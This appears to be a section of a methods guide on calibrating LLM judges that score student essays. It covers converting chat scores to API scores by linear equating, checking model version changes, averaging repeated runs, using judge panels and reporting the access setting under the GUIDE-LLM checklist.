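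A judge that sees one essay at a time may score essays within a narrow range. Describing in the rubric what each score means could give the judge a standard for comparison without putting a different conversation history before each essay.

Pinning a version works only if the request reaches that version. Marks and Vollberg sent their requests through OpenRouter, a forwarding service that offers no fixed snapshots and may route requests for the same model name to different deployments over time. They requested a temperature of 0.5, but three of their models may have run at another value, and OpenRouter did not report the temperature it applied. Calling the provider directly avoids the uncertainty that forwarding adds.

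### Linear equating on a reference set

If the lecturer already has marks from chat and can't repeat them through the API, they can convert them. They first score a reference set in both settings, then use linear equating, which matches the average and the spread (standard deviation) of the two sets of scores. A chat score one standard deviation above the chat average becomes an API score one standard deviation above the API average:

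adjusted = m_API + (s_API / s_chat) × (score − m_chat)

Here m is the average score on the reference set and s is the spread. Suppose that chat scores average 7.2 with a spread of 1.0, and API scores for the same essays average 6.6 with a spread of 1.5. A chat score of 8.0 then becomes

6.6 + (1.5 / 1.0) × (8.0 − 7.2) = 7.8

Subtracting the average difference of 0.6 from every score would give 7.4 instead. The two methods differ most for essays far from the average.

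| Chat score | After linear equating | After subtracting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 9.5 | 10.05 | 8.9 |

The last equated score is above the maximum of 10, so the lecturer would have to cap it. The formula also multiplies distances from the average by 1.5, so two chat runs that differ by 1 point by chance differ by 1.5 points after conversion.

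The spreads should be calculated from each essay's average score over several runs, because variation between runs widens the spread of single scores. Suppose the essays' expected scores have a spread of 1.0 in both settings, API scores never vary between runs, and chat scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.0. Single chat scores would then have a spread of about 1.4. The formula would multiply each chat score's distance from the average by about 0.7, moving the scores closer together when they needed no correction.

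No published test appears to have used linear equating to convert chat scores to API scores, but Sunkavalli used it to bring judges closer to human scores on the Brazilian essays. With 100 reference essays, the typical error on other essays was 154 points out of 1,000, compared with 160 when the correction only shifted the average, a difference too small to be conclusive. A more flexible method, equipercentile equating, maps each percentile of one set of scores to the same percentile of the other. Its typical error was 178 points, because it followed chance irregularities in the reference set. A simple correction is a sensible default when the reference set is small.

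The reference essays also need to cover the whole range of scores. For each of two judges, Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line relating the old and new versions' scores on 24 reference proposals, then applied it to other proposals. The average mismatch grew for both judges. For Gemma it became more than thirteen times as large, partly because the old version had scored the reference proposals within a two-point range, which left too little information to estimate the slope.

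### What a conversion cannot repair

Linear equating can't correct a ranking that differs between chat and the API. If essay A gets 8.0 in chat and essay B gets 7.0, the example formula converts these scores to 7.8 and 6.3, so A stays ahead even if B would have scored higher through the API. If two essays received the same score in chat but would have received different scores through the API, no formula that uses only the chat score can separate them.

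Zhang and Yang found this problem in Gemma's upgrade. The new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 standard deviations higher. A straight line fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed. The same was true of Qwen, whose average was much easier to correct.

They propose a check of about 200 calls on reference texts before a new version takes over, and a lecturer could use the same questions to compare chat with an API:

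- If more than half of the new scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good texts from bad ones, it should not be used.
- If the two rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version do, the texts need rescoring, or the old judge should stay in place.
- If only the general level has moved, and more than 10% of texts land on a different side of the pass mark, a correction is appropriate.

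The middle rule may be stricter than the researchers intended. All three upgrades they studied changed rankings more than repeated runs did, including Qwen's, which they treat mainly as a shift in the average score.

They later applied the check to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and it recommended a correction. On the larger pool, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold. Correction reduced this to 19%, which is still almost one proposal in five.

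A correction also stops being valid when either model changes. OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, the API model that two large audits had compared with ChatGPT that spring. A correction fitted to its scores in May would have been useful for about three months at most. The lecturer should record both model names and the date with each correction, and regularly rescore a reference set, for example with the 20-essay monitor that Sunkavalli tested.

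### Adding a scored example to the prompt

Another approach is to show the judge a scored example, so that it has the same reference point in both settings. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions with four replies each. GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 1 to 10, and its scoring of a question counted as correct only if the best reply got the highest score, with no ties. The example came from another question, and GPT-5.4 had scored it beforehand.

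The table also includes a cheaper addition, a one-sentence criterion for each type of question (for mathematics, whether the argument is valid). Costs are relative to one call per reply with the ordinary prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| With a scored good reply | 72.4% | 81.0% | not reported |
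| With a scored bad reply | 73.8% | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% | 5.3× |

With one call, the scored example raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. An example from a different type of question worked as well as a good one from the same type, which suggests that examples mainly helped the judge use the scale, not understand the subject. When the researchers averaged eight scores, the example made no clear difference to accuracy and added to the cost.

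The test measured whether the judge put the best reply first. Scoring every reply more harshly or leniently by the same amount wouldn't change that, so the test doesn't show whether an example brings the average scores in the two settings closer together. The example can also pull scores toward its own mark, as reference answers with low marks did for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges. A lecturer who tries this should paste the same example with the same mark in both settings and measure the gap again.

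### Using the whole score distribution

If the API returns the probability of each score, a script can calculate the judge's expected score directly:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

Here s is a possible score and P(s) is its probability. If the judge outputs only a number, this average can be computed from one call. Otherwise it would take many runs at temperature 1 to estimate.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this average with the most likely score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several ways of asking for a judgement. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the better of two replies a higher score on the benchmark RewardBench, when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 9. A tie counted as half correct.

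| Judge | Explanation before score | Likeliest score | Average of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most likely score was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs. The averages identified the better reply in 72% of these ties.

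The method worked best when the judge gave no explanation before scoring. Writing an explanation committed the judge to one line of argument and narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The probabilities after an explanation cover only the scores that could follow that explanation, so they miss the variation between explanations.

Ordinary chat windows don't show these probabilities, so a chat user would have to estimate the average from repeated runs. Many newer API models don't return them either. In a developers' forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message saying the probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although the user still received some from GPT-5.1. The method is therefore most practical with older models and models evaluators run themselves.

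### Averaging repeats and using several judges

Averaging repeated scores removes run-to-run variation but leaves any bias. If a judge is off by b points on average and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of an average of k runs is

√(b² + σ²/k)

Suppose chat scores average 0.6 points higher than API scores, and the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 1.0. A single chat score then typically differs from the API's expected score by 1.17 points. Averaging 5 runs reduces this difference to 0.75 and averaging 20 reduces it to 0.64, but more runs can't reduce it below 0.6.

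In Sunkavalli's essay audit, repeating the calls would reduce only the run-to-run variation, which made up 7.8% of the total variation in scores. Differences in the judges' general severity made up 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3%.

Averaging repeated scores can still help to rank work. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, and averaging three gave about two thirds of that gain. Part of the gain came from fewer ties for the top score, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Averaging helped even at temperature 0, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1%. Eight API scores cost only five times as much as one, because the input was billed once. In a chat window, the same procedure takes eight separate chats per text.

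A panel of different models can reduce errors that its members don't share. However, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they share many. Nine judges from seven model families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

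n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

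The panel was right on 72.0% of items in the first dataset, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges with the same individual error rates.

But Kohli needed the human answers to identify the best judge. The average judge in the first dataset was right on about 67.5% of items, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. An evaluator with no human scores may therefore reasonably prefer a panel.

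A panel also doesn't remove a setting effect that its members share. If the setting shifts their scores by different amounts, the effect on the panel's score depends on how the evaluator combines them. If the eight models that scored the contested statement about human evolution in February 2026 had formed a panel, its mean score would have been 7.8 points lower in chat than through the API, but its median only 3.2 points lower. The median therefore partly protects against one judge that behaves very differently in chat, as Grok 4.1 Fast did. The drawback is that the evaluator must keep track of eight models, any of which may change.

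### Limiting the claim and reporting the setting

When the lecturer can neither remove nor correct the difference, they can still describe the result accurately by saying what they tested, as in "GPT-6 Sol gave these essays an average of 6.6 through the API." Writing "ChatGPT would give these essays 6.6" would be a prediction about a setting they did not test.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, introduced GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 items to report in studies that use language models. Under item B.2, researchers report "model access", such as an API, a web interface or a local installation, and "context mode", such as chat or separate calls. According to the *GUIDE-LLM* template, access modes may influence responses, for instance because of differences in model routing.

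Other items cover the exact version and date of access, settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, memory across sessions, the prompts, and how researchers processed unusable replies. Feuerriegel and colleagues asked experts to vote on the items in two rounds, with 68 experts in the first and 80 in the second, and kept those that more than two thirds wanted to include. They acknowledge that some of the experts who voted also helped write the checklist.

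Some checklist answers need an explanation. Marks and Vollberg, who published a completed checklist with their study, answered "No" to the item on persistent memory but added that, in one condition, they had written each model's earlier answers into its prompts. Without that note, a reader could have assumed that no model saw its earlier answers when giving a rating.

Chat users can't complete every item in the template, because a chat product's system prompt is hidden and the API doesn't reveal it. They can report only that such a prompt was probably present and that its text is unknown. According to the template, system-wide instructions are often not directly visible but can be accessed through the API, which is true of instructions that a developer writes for an API call.

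For the lecturer's trial in ChatGPT, a useful report might read: "GPT-6 Sol at Medium in the ChatGPT web app, Plus plan, 1–3 December 2026; a new Unpersonalized temporary chat for each essay; five runs per essay; hidden system prompt unknown; two refusals." Another evaluator could then repeat the procedure and would know which parts OpenAI might have changed since.
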